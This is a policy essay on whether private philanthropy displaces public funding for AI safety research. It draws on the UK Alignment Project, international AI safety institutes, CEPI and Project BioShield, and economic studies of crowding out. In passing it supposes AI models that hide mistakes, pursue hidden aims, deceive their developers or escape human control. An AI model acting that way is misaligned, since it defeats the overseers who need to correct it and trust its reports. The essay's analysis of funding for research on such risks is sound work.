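Governments might have pooled little money for AI safety research even if Coefficient Giving had never made a grant. They compete for AI companies and disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the United States has pulled back from international bodies. Governments may also prefer to fund their own institutes, or to write rules instead of paying for research. The field is also so new that they may not have had time to set up a joint fund.

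Halving private spending would be one way to tell these explanations apart from displacement. Public spending should rise to fill part of the gap if private money is keeping governments out, and would change little if they stay out for other reasons. Nobody can run this experiment, but each explanation also implies something about where and when governments spend money.

### Competition for industry, and Washington's distance

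Governments that worry about AI also want AI companies to set up in their countries. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs in February 2025 that he wanted one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and that this would be impossible unless Britain dealt with AI's risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When the government launched the Alignment Project that July, it promised in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that solving alignment would help maintain Britain's "competitive edge".

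If competition between countries is what limits international public funding, governments will fund safety research that helps their own scientists and companies, whatever private funders do, and will hesitate to fund anyone else's. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project fits this, because CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handles the money, set aside up to $1 million for Canadian research. Private funding taking the place of public funding would not explain a preference for researchers in Canada. However, most countries' research councils favour domestic researchers in every field, so this is weak evidence of rivalry over AI.

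American politics is a more obvious obstacle. In November 2024 the United States became the first chair of an international network of AI safety institutes. Three months later, under President Trump, it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, as did Britain. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI. A pooled fund without the United States would lack the country where most frontier labs are based.

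If the American government is the main obstacle, contributions should change after elections rather than after large foundation grants. This fits events fairly well, since American support for international work on AI weakened when the president changed, before Coefficient's spending rose sharply. But the United States did not withdraw completely. Its representatives met the network's other members at a machine-learning conference in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project. The Trump administration may therefore object less to alignment research than to paying for it through an international body.

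None of this explains why other countries have not gone ahead without the United States. Germany, Japan and Norway founded the vaccine fund CEPI without waiting for American money, and they could do the same for AI.

### Doubt about the danger

Uncertainty about AI can give a finance minister who wants to wait a reason to do so. Governments are making major decisions about AI "under great uncertainty", the United Nations (2026) said when the UN panel released its preliminary report. Even alarming warnings are hedged. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the passage to MPs, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's (2026) *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

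If governments hold back because they doubt the risk, they would spend more as the evidence became more alarming, even while private spending was also rising. Under the displacement view, rising private spending would hold them back.

Britain's spending in 2026 offers a rough test of whether private money displaces public money. Coefficient expected to almost triple its AI safety commitments that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that the British Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months. The government evidently did not think private donors had made public spending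 unnecessary. But much of the £500 million may go to cyber defence for public services, which foundations were never likely to pay for, so foundations could still be displacing public money for alignment research.

Governments may also be staying out because the field is new. The network of institutes dates from late 2024, and the UN panel's first full report is not due until 2027. If governments only need time, pooled money will grow as these bodies mature, even if foundations keep giving more, but it is too early to test that prediction. Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened. They launched CEPI within about a year of the end of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster.

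### National institutes and international rules

A government that sets up its own institute chooses the staff and the research, and can keep the findings secret if they bear on national security. It gives up some of that control when it pays into a pooled fund. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

If governments prefer to fund national institutes, they will spend more on AI safety at home while their joint funds stay small. If private spending displaces public funding, it should hold down both, at least for research that private funders also support. The British figures point towards a preference for national institutes. The £500 million in the Budget is more than 18 times the £27 million that the Alignment Project had raised from all its backers by February 2026, although the two sums pay for different work.

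Regulation is another alternative to grants, and it costs taxpayers less because companies bear most of the cost of compliance. Burnham said in September 2026 that governments must take the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to tech companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). If labs cut their safety spending, a government that thinks this way would order them to do more, while one that had been relying on private money would have to replace it with its own.

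Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" is mostly about rules. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on four principles:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
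- Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The announcement includes no pooled fund and no request for national contributions. Burnham did offer other governments the expertise of the AI Security Institute, so British taxpayers would cover some of the cost of making frontier models safer for everyone. The £500 million that Burnham's office announced alongside the Compact is for work in Britain. Negotiations have barely begun, so the G20 could still add money. The proposal leaves open who would pay the independent experts, who Burnham suggested might work inside the labs.

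### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest thing to a pooled public fund for AI safety research. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and invited governments, philanthropists and companies to add to it. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million.

| Type of backer | At the launch in July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and publicly backed bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australian AI Safety Institute |
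| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, donor funds and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

The British government has announced OpenAI's share, £5.6 million, but its announcements do not show how the rest is split among governments, companies and foundations. OpenAI's gift is 21 per cent of the total and almost half of the £12 million that the project added after its launch. Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences are also backers, so the private share is probably well above a fifth. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, apparently on top of the cash.

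Demand far exceeded the money available. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

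Many of the winners come from outside the usual group of AI safety researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make AI training results easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

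#### Who picks the grants

Specialists at the AI Security Institute judged the short first-round applications on relevance, originality, feasibility, practical use and the strength of the team. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a separate panel assessed the final versions and a selection board made the decisions, to prevent the specialists from favouring applicants they had helped.

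But each backer could still review and score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Private investors could offer companies venture capital in return for shares. The Canadian money went through CIFAR's own programme, which paid for two projects by researchers at the Alberta institute Amii (2026). Narayan calls the project a "funding consortium", which is more accurate than "fund" because its members share a selection process but do not pool all their money.

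OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's gift as a way to fund more of the projects that the institute had already vetted, without a separate selection process or any influence over the institute's choices. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60. The project's research focus is guided by an advisory board whose members include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

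#### Joining public money or filling a gap?

The Alignment Project can be read as a case of public money attracting private money. A government body designed it, runs it and leads the selection, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined only after it had started. OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting research outside the labs have little to do with saving governments money. It thinks labs have no special advantage in many kinds of useful work, and it wants somebody to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods failed.

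It can also look like private money filling a gap that governments left. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" at the launch. Yet Britain built the project around outside contributions from the start. OpenAI's £5.6 million is little more than 1 per cent of the £500 million that Britain later found in one Budget, so Britain could have paid it. Which reading is right depends on what the British government would have contributed if no company had offered anything. A breakdown of public and private money at each stage would at least show whether Britain's share fell as OpenAI's money arrived.

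The government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but it had not opened by August. According to the institute's project page that month, applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute did expect to offer other academic grants.

By then Irving was running Resolution, the new alignment nonprofit. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times what the Alignment Project raised from all its backers. The timing alone doesn't show that private money replaced public money. The institute gave no reason for missing the second round, and it could have lost its chief scientist to a richer employer without any minister deciding to spend less. If the grant and the missed round are connected, the grant may have drawn staff away from the institute rather than led the government to cut funding.

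### Who pays for other international work

The network of AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and other material made by AI) at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the breakdown in its fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch…*.

| Who pledged | Amount | Terms |
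|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | One fiscal year, including wider AI work in partner countries |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year | Four years, through its own institute |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year | Through its national science agency |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Academic research on the network's agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Money from labs and philanthropists |
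| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | For 2025 |

The pledges add up to $11.27 million if one year of each is counted, and 38 per cent of that came from outside government. Counting all four years of South Korea's pledge raises the total to $16.67 million and lowers the non-government share to about 25 per cent. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of the American money may never have reached researchers.

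The governments announced the pledges together but did not create a pooled fund. South Korea and Australia each planned to spend their money through their own bodies, and the network's other seven founding members, including Britain, Japan and the EU, pledged nothing in this round. That fits a preference for national programmes. The choice of subject also supports the view that doubt about the danger affects what governments fund. AI-generated sexual images of children and AI-assisted fraud already had victims in 2024, and governments found it easier to fund work on those harms than on the possibility that a future model might escape human control.

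The network divides most of its other work among its members. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint test, on a model made by Meta, and Australia and Canada later led the writing of its research agenda on AI-generated content. A country that leads a task pays its own staff, so the network can operate without a large joint budget. However, it depends on members that can afford to lend staff.

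Britain pays for much of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, chaired by Bengio. The British government started the report after hosting the first AI summit in 2023, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. About thirty countries nominate experts to advise on it. Britain seems to think the report is worth having even if it pays most of the bill, and it can afford to because reviewing research costs far less than doing it.

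The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is cheaper still. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and publish a report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. They are unpaid, according to Sorbonne University's *Open Call for candidates*. Citizen Portal reports that the UN's digital technology office and two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, staff the panel's secretariat. Governments therefore probably support the panel mainly through money they already give the UN.

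The panel doesn't pay its members, so they have to earn a living elsewhere, and private money can reach the panel that way. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports close ties between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed.

The UN has considered ways for countries to pool money for AI, but mainly for purposes other than safety. Its secretary-general produced a report on voluntary financing for AI "capacity building", according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. That usually means helping poorer countries get the skills and computing power to use AI. Guterres (2026), the secretary-general, told the New Delhi AI summit that the UN panel would help countries take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. A government whose universities can barely afford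 AI chips may care more about access to the technology than about aligning it, and probably would even if no foundation had ever paid for safety research.

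## Whether AI safety has a market that epidemic vaccines lacked

Governments pooled money for epidemic vaccines even though they compete over industry and worry about their budgets. A simple explanation for the difference with AI safety is that those vaccines had hardly any paying customers, whereas AI labs have plenty. Whether this explanation is right depends on why companies stayed out of epidemic vaccines and how much AI safety research the labs' customers pay for.

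### Why companies left the vaccines unfinished

Researchers had tested at least seven candidate Ebola vaccines in monkeys by 2009, with encouraging results, according to *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015). Only one was tested in healthy volunteers before the West African epidemic, and its developers later abandoned it.

Going further would have cost far more. Developing a vaccine, including building the factory, costs about $500 million for the simplest and $1 billion or more for the most complex. Only about 7 per cent of projects that reach laboratory and animal tests lead to a licensed vaccine. The universities and small biotechnology firms that discover most vaccines can't afford human trials, so they have to persuade an investor or one of the four big manufacturers to take over. Plotkin and colleagues call the gap between good animal results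 and the first evidence in people the "valley of death".

Manufacturers accept such costs and odds for a vaccine that every child will need, but Ebola offers no such steady demand, since outbreaks are rare and nobody knows where or when the next one will come. The rarity of outbreaks also limits research, because scientists need an outbreak to confirm that a vaccine protects people. A company might wait ten years to run its last trial and then see the outbreak end before it had enough data.

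When an outbreak comes, the people who need the vaccine mostly live in countries that can't pay much for it. Even rich buyers push prices down in an emergency. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the government pressed Bayer to sell its antibiotic Cipro for less, and Bayer cut the price from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet. A company deciding whether to develop a vaccine has to expect similar pressure during an outbreak, the only time it could earn its money back.

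These problems compound. Suppose a company could finish an Ebola vaccine for $500 million and knew that it would work. There is a 30 per cent chance of a large outbreak before the patent expires, in which case health ministries and charities would buy 5 million doses at $20 each. The expected revenue is 30 per cent of $100 million, or $30 million, so the company expects to lose $470 million before manufacturing costs. To break even, it would have to charge $333 a dose during an epidemic. If buyers negotiated the price down to $5, the expected revenue would be only $7.5 million.

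Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, mostly blames the lack of a vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, on who the patients are. He said in October 2026 that a vaccine would already exist if the outbreak had struck Western countries, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Blames Global Neglect for Lack of Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026). But poverty can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had the same trouble getting vaccines for anthrax and smallpox.

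### BioShield, or the government as customer

After the 2001 attacks, the American government wanted drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but companies had developed few. Industry representatives told Congress there was no real market because the diseases were so uncommon. Congress responded with Project BioShield, a 2004 law backed by about $5.6 billion for the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011).

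BioShield let the health secretary promise to buy a product up to eight years before its maker expected to deliver it. The doses would go into a national stockpile, so the sale did not depend on an attack. In the Ebola example, a guaranteed order for 5 million doses at $110 each would give the company a reason to start work, because it would bring in $550 million whether or not an outbreak came.

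A guaranteed buyer doesn't help a company that runs out of money before it can deliver. BioShield at first paid only when the company delivered a substantial part of the order, so small firms had to finance years of trials themselves. In 2006 Congress allowed the government to pay up to half of an award earlier, as the company reached agreed milestones.

The guarantee also depended on later Congresses, which had taken $1.46 billion out of the account by 2011, more than a quarter of the total. Some of that went to developing the same kinds of drugs and vaccines, and some to pandemic flu. By 2011 the government had committed about $2.5 billion to products against anthrax, botulism, radiation and smallpox.

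BioShield was an entirely national programme. The United States expected to protect its own people and could afford to do so alone, so it did not need partners. The lack of customers can therefore explain why vaccines needed public money, but it does not by itself explain why governments put that money into a common fund.

### CEPI and the foundations that helped to start it

Ebola mostly threatened countries that could not afford a program like BioShield, and no rich country had enough at stake to pay for the whole range of neglected vaccines. Plotkin and colleagues proposed an international fund that would start with at least $2 billion, which they considered modest compared with the estimated $8 billion that the Ebola emergency had already cost. The fund would pay to develop vaccines from early research up to the large final trials, and to keep a small stockpile for emergencies. A drug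 company, probably with government help, would still have to run the final trials.

They expected donor governments to provide half the money, and foundations and industry the other half. Jeremy Farrar, one of the three, ran Wellcome, the British medical research charity. Adel Mahmoud, a former head of vaccines at the drug company Merck, said the response had been positive but they still had to talk to "philanthropists and governments" about paying for it, according to Princeton SPIA's *Global Vaccine-Development Fund Could Save Thousands of Lives, Billions of Dollars* (2015).

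Eighteen months later CEPI launched at Davos. Its founders were Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. Japan promised $125 million over five years and Norway $120 million, while Germany began with a much smaller payment for one year. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome promised $100 million each, together about 43 per cent of CEPI's initial $460 million.

CEPI says that more than 30 governments and the European Commission now back it, and that Gates and Wellcome are still its main philanthropic supporters. It wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031. Devex reports that it had secured $1.1 billion of this, partly in early pledges and partly in money carried over from Gates, Wellcome and other philanthropic backers, leaving $2.5 billion to raise. In September 2026 Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million, and Ethiopia promised to keep contributing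 (CEPI 2026). The Norwegian and British pledges together would cover just under a tenth of the $2.5 billion CEPI still needed.

The full budget would be $720 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

Foundations were paying for vaccine research before CEPI existed, a foundation's director helped to propose it, and two foundations helped to found it. Germany, Japan and Norway still joined. Wealthy donors are active in both fields, so their presence can't explain why governments pooled money for epidemic vaccines and hardly any for AI safety. The difference in private money is that AI has companies with products to sell.

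Another difference may be that Gates and Wellcome put their money into CEPI, a fund they shared with governments, whereas Coefficient mostly makes its own grants. A government that joined CEPI got some say over charitable money as well as its own, but starting a separate programme alongside Coefficient's gives it no comparable say.

### A virus that the pooled fund had not prepared for

A pooled fund can also leave gaps. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, and it caused another in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. CEPI had existed for nine years when a third outbreak became an international emergency in 2026. No Bundibugyo vaccine was then at an advanced stage of development, according to *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* by Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

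By 13 September there had been more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

The gap arose partly because many researchers had prioritized Sudan virus, another type of Ebola, which they expected to cause the next outbreak. Vaccines against it were further along. Leonie Mayer, who studies Ebola vaccines in Hamburg, thinks a Bundibugyo vaccine should be fairly easy to make, but says scientists can't prepare one for every possible pathogen. Torsten Feldt, a doctor of tropical medicine in Düsseldorf, calls the years since 2012 a missed opportunity. Both spoke to Deutsche Welle, in an article carried by allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

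CEPI responded with more than $60 million for several possible vaccines. Gavi approved up to $40 million to help manufacturers build capacity before they know whether they will have a product to sell. People in the field call money like CEPI's "push" funding, because it pays for research, and money like Gavi's "pull" funding, because it lowers manufacturers' commercial risk. BioShield initially provided almost only pull funding.

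The existing fund, CEPI, did save time. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and that volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the Congo reported its first case. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, but they concede that the outbreak was still spreading. A pooled fund for AI safety would face the same choice between preparing for the failure most experts expect and preparing for one they consider less likely.

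### What AI customers will pay for

A bank that lets an AI agent reconcile its accounts loses money if the agent invents a payment, ignores an instruction or lets an attacker in. None of the conditions that deterred vaccine companies applies here. The bank needs the service every day and can afford a good price. It can also try two models on its own work and choose the more reliable one, without waiting for an emergency to find out whether they work.

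Labs also need safety research for their own use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's public share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A lab that hands research to its own models needs to know that they aren't hiding mistakes or pursuing some other aim, so it has a commercial reason to study deception before any customer asks it to.

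Anthropic describes safety research as partly commercial. In October 2026 it listed research on AI safety and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, among activities that have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping such work in-house.

The same announcement created a fund for other kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. If stockholders approve, the fund will start with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares and receive more as the company grows. The announcement gives the example of helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

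So Anthropic has separated its beneficial work that also makes money from the work that doesn't, and has put safety research in the first group. It published the statement about a week before it filed to sell shares to the public, when it had good reason to assure investors that safety work is worth paying for. The statement also covers safety research as a whole, so it could be true even if some of that research earns nothing.

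Customers pay only for the safety they can notice. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair. Much of AI safety is a credence good. Two models might both do a bank's accounts perfectly, even though one of them would deceive its developers if it had the chance to escape their control. The bank can't tell which is which, so it won't pay extra for the safer one unless somebody it trusts can.

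Customers also want a model to follow their own instructions, which isn't always good for everyone else. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen protects millions of strangers, but the refusals bring in little revenue, and mistaken ones annoy biologists doing legitimate work. Labs build such safeguards anyway, partly from conviction and partly because they fear scandal, lawsuits and new laws. To the extent that labs are responding to the threat of lawsuits and new laws, governments have created demand for safeguards, much as BioShield did for smallpox vaccine, but without buying anything.

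### Work that few customers want

A lab can profit from using a safety method, but it loses its advantage once it publishes the method and rivals copy it. Labs still have some reason to publish, partly because good researchers like to publish and may choose an employer that lets them. Publishing could also help a careless rival avoid a disaster that could lead to strict rules for the whole industry. These motives should be strongest for findings that help everybody a little and weakest for those that distinguish a product from its competitors.

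Testing a competitor's model is even harder to sell. The competitor does not want to give a rival access to its systems, and customers would suspect that the results were advertising. An independent tester could charge large buyers or insurers, who want to know which model to trust. But they would mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank, for example, has no special reason to pay for a test of whether the model it uses could help someone build a weapon.

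Companies do sometimes pay to have other companies in their industry inspected. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to examine every member's plants. They understood that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry, and AI labs might reason the same way. But the power companies set up the institute only after an accident, and most of them had local monopolies, so they weren't competing for customers with the companies whose staff inspected them.

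Preparing society for AI failures is the safety work that most resembles epidemic vaccines. A hospital may need a plan in case AI-assisted hackers shut down its records, and a town may need one for an attack on its water supply. These failures are rare and hard to predict, and many of the people who need protection can't pay for it. According to Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation intends to concentrate its cybersecurity work on organisations with fewer resources, because large companies can spend heavily on defending their own systems with AI.

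A government can also be a customer for AI safety. The money Britain set aside in its 2026 Budget to protect schools, hospitals and councils resembles BioShield more than CEPI, because a rich country is buying protection for itself. Poorer countries can't do this as easily, and the comparison with Ebola fits them best.

A company that pays for evidence against launching its own product may lose money by finding it. Suppose a launch is worth $2 billion to a lab, and a study might reveal an unfixable flaw that would cost the lab $500 million and everyone else $5 billion if the product were launched. The lab would still gain $1.5 billion by launching with the flaw. The study therefore has no commercial value to the lab, because no result would change a purely commercial decision. But if the study found the flaw and the lab cancelled the launch, the world as a whole would be $3.5 billion better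 off, leaving aside what customers gain from the product.

Vaccine companies expected to earn too little from an Ebola vaccine, but it would not have hurt their other products, whereas safety research can hurt an AI lab's own products. Labs still have a reason to look for flaws that they can repair cheaply, or that would embarrass them soon after a launch. They lose that incentive when the remedy is a long delay and the harm would fall mainly on other people.

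Companies that offer shares must look for risks to investors in particular. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote far less about the risks to everybody else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is meant for investors, so its contents are poor evidence of what a company cares about, but they do show which risks the law requires it to disclose.

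Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that Anthropic won't slow the development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A lab can evidently accept some delay its customers have not asked for. But a six-week delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if its own researchers found a reason to wait two years.

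| Kind of work | Who has a commercial reason to pay | How far the contrast with epidemic vaccines holds |
|---|---|---|
| Making models reliable, secure and good at following instructions | Customers, all the time | Almost completely |
| Looking for deception and other hidden faults in a lab's own models | The lab, up to what the faults would cost it | In large part |
| Refusing dangerous requests | The lab, if it fears scandal, lawsuits or new laws | In part |
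| Publishing methods that rivals can use | The lab, for recruitment and reputation | Weakly |
| Testing competitors' models | Large buyers and insurers, for risks to themselves | Weakly |
| Preparing society for failures | Organisations rich enough to protect themselves | Hardly at all for everyone else |
| Finding results that argue against a launch | Almost nobody, and the lab may lose by it | Not at all |

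A government could reasonably leave the work in the first row to the labs, since a pooled fund would mostly pay for work that companies need to do anyway. The market doesn't justify leaving them the work in the last few rows. Governments have pooled hardly any money for that work either, so the lack of paying customers was evidently not enough to make them do it.

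## Whether governments spend less when private funders spend more

In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian explained why one funder might cut back when another gives more. They modelled people who each decide how much to give to a shared cause. These people care about the total the cause receives and how much money they have left, but not about who gave what. If one of them gives more, the others give less and spend the savings on something else.

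Suppose a government taxes each of these people $20 and gives the money to the cause. Anyone who was giving at least $20 gives $20 less, so the tax increases total funding only if some of them were giving less than $20. By the same reasoning, a government that cares only about how much research gets done would trim its AI safety budget when Coefficient Giving makes a large grant.

James Andreoni, another economist, argued in 1990 that people also get a "warm glow" from giving, which a neighbour's gift can't provide, so they cut their own giving by less than the neighbour adds. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), he taxed participants to pay for a public good and found that they reduced their voluntary contributions by less than the tax. Ministers may also get a warm glow from public spending, since they can take credit for an institute their government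 runs but not for one a foundation runs.

Like most studies of displacement, Andreoni's experiment tests whether public money displaces private gifts. The question for AI safety is the reverse, and the answer could be different because a government sets its budget months ahead and needs a legislature to approve it, while a donor can change a gift in an afternoon.

### A government with a target

Suppose a government wants g + s × p = 100, where g is its own spending on safety research, p is private spending, and s is how much public spending each private dollar replaces. The value of s is 1 if private research is exactly what the government would have paid for, and 0 if it is of no use to the government. The table shows what happens when private spending rises from 60 to 80.

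| s | Public spending when p is 60 | Public spending when p is 80 | Change in public spending | Change in public and private spending together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | −10 | +10 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | +20 |

The value of s probably varies a lot within AI safety. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack its power grid gets little from a foundation's grant for mathematical proofs, so s is close to 0. If the government wants the same proofs as the foundation, and the foundation publishes them, s is close to 1.

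Public spending can't fall below zero. If s is 1 and private funders already spend 100, the government spends nothing, and any further private money adds to the total in full. This makes displacement hard to detect in international funding, where governments have pooled so little that they have hardly anything left to cut. If private money has kept them from offering more, no budget records the amount they would have offered.

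A fixed target of 100 is also unrealistic. Suppose instead that a government has 940 to spend on everything, counts the foundation's 60 as part of what is available, and wants a tenth of the combined 1,000 to go to safety. It then spends 40. If the foundation gives 80, the government wants a tenth of 1,020, which is 102, and spends 22. It cuts its spending by 18 instead of 20, because the foundation's extra 20 raises the government's target by 2.

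Private money might also raise the government's target, for example by paying for testing software that a public institute can use, which makes a public programme cheaper to start. If s is 0.5 and the extra 20 of private money leads the government to aim for 115 instead of 100, it spends 75, which is 5 more than before, an effect called crowding in.

The model also assumes that private spending doesn't depend on public spending, but foundations take into account what governments fund. A foundation that looks for neglected causes will give the most to those with the least government funding. Public spending will then be low wherever private spending is high, even if no government has reacted to private spending.

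### Gifts to colleges and charities

American public colleges are a good place to look for displacement because both state governments and private donors fund them. Becker and Lindsay (1994), in *Does the Government Free Ride?*, asked whether states spend less on these colleges when donors give more.

Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, examined more than 1,000 public colleges and universities over several years. Each dollar of private gifts displaced 83 cents of state funding, even after Sav allowed for the business cycle and changes in states' spending priorities. In the model above, that would make s about 0.83. Sav compares this result with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s, so the rate has varied over time.

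The loss of state funding also differs by type of college. Research universities lost 71 cents for each dollar of gifts, universities that mainly offer master's degrees lost 87 cents, and two-year colleges lost $1.10. A loss of more than a dollar is hard to explain as substitution alone, because it means the gift left the college poorer. Research universities may have kept more because donors paid for things the state would not have bought, such as a new professorship in an obscure subject.

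*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) used the tax returns of a large number of American nonprofits to test whether private donations and government grants affect each other. It found no evidence that private donations changed government grants. Government grants did bring in more private donations, especially for young charities, which makes sense if donors know little about a new charity and take a government grant as a sign of quality.

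Sav and Heutel may both be right. A state legislature decides every year how much to give its colleges and can see in their accounts how much donors gave. An official who awards grants to charities has less reason to look at each charity's other income, and may even prefer charities that have some. Finding no evidence of an effect also doesn't show that there is none.

### Health aid and the argument over its data

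Health aid is the most closely studied case of outside money changing what governments spend. It is an imperfect comparison with private funding because most of it comes from other governments, but the recipient government faces the same temptation to cut its own health spending whether the money is public or private.

*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) compared health aid with governments' health spending from their own revenue between 1995 and 2006. For every dollar of health aid that went to a government, its own health spending fell by between 43 cents and $1.14. Aid to non-government organisations increased governments' own health spending. The Gates Foundation, a large health donor, paid for the study.

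The data were poor because governments, particularly in the poorest countries, had often failed to report spending for entire years, and because figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Monetary Fund were hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

In a May 2012 essay, two Stanford researchers, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, reanalysed the data and concluded that a few unusual countries and doubtful figures explained the result. They said they had adjusted for lasting differences between countries, but their published results mistakenly left that adjustment out. When they included it, the effect was about as large as Lu and colleagues had found, and they withdrew the essay the next month (Batniji and Bendavid 2012, *Retraction*).

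David Roodman's criticism has held up better. He argued that governments that spend little on health may attract more aid, which would produce the same pattern without any displacement. Lu and colleagues had used a statistical method meant to rule this out, but its assumptions have to be tested, and the test becomes unreliable if the method uses too many instrumental variables. When Roodman used fewer, the assumptions began to fail the test. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he accepts that the correlation may well be real and doubts only that anyone has shown what causes it. He also notes that if aid replaced domestic spending completely, America's HIV programme would not have put any more patients on treatment, which is hard to believe.

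Lu's team stood by the finding. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) estimated the displacement at 46 cents on the dollar, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 67 cents. They acknowledged that very few countries report their spending by sector in enough detail to show where the displaced money went.

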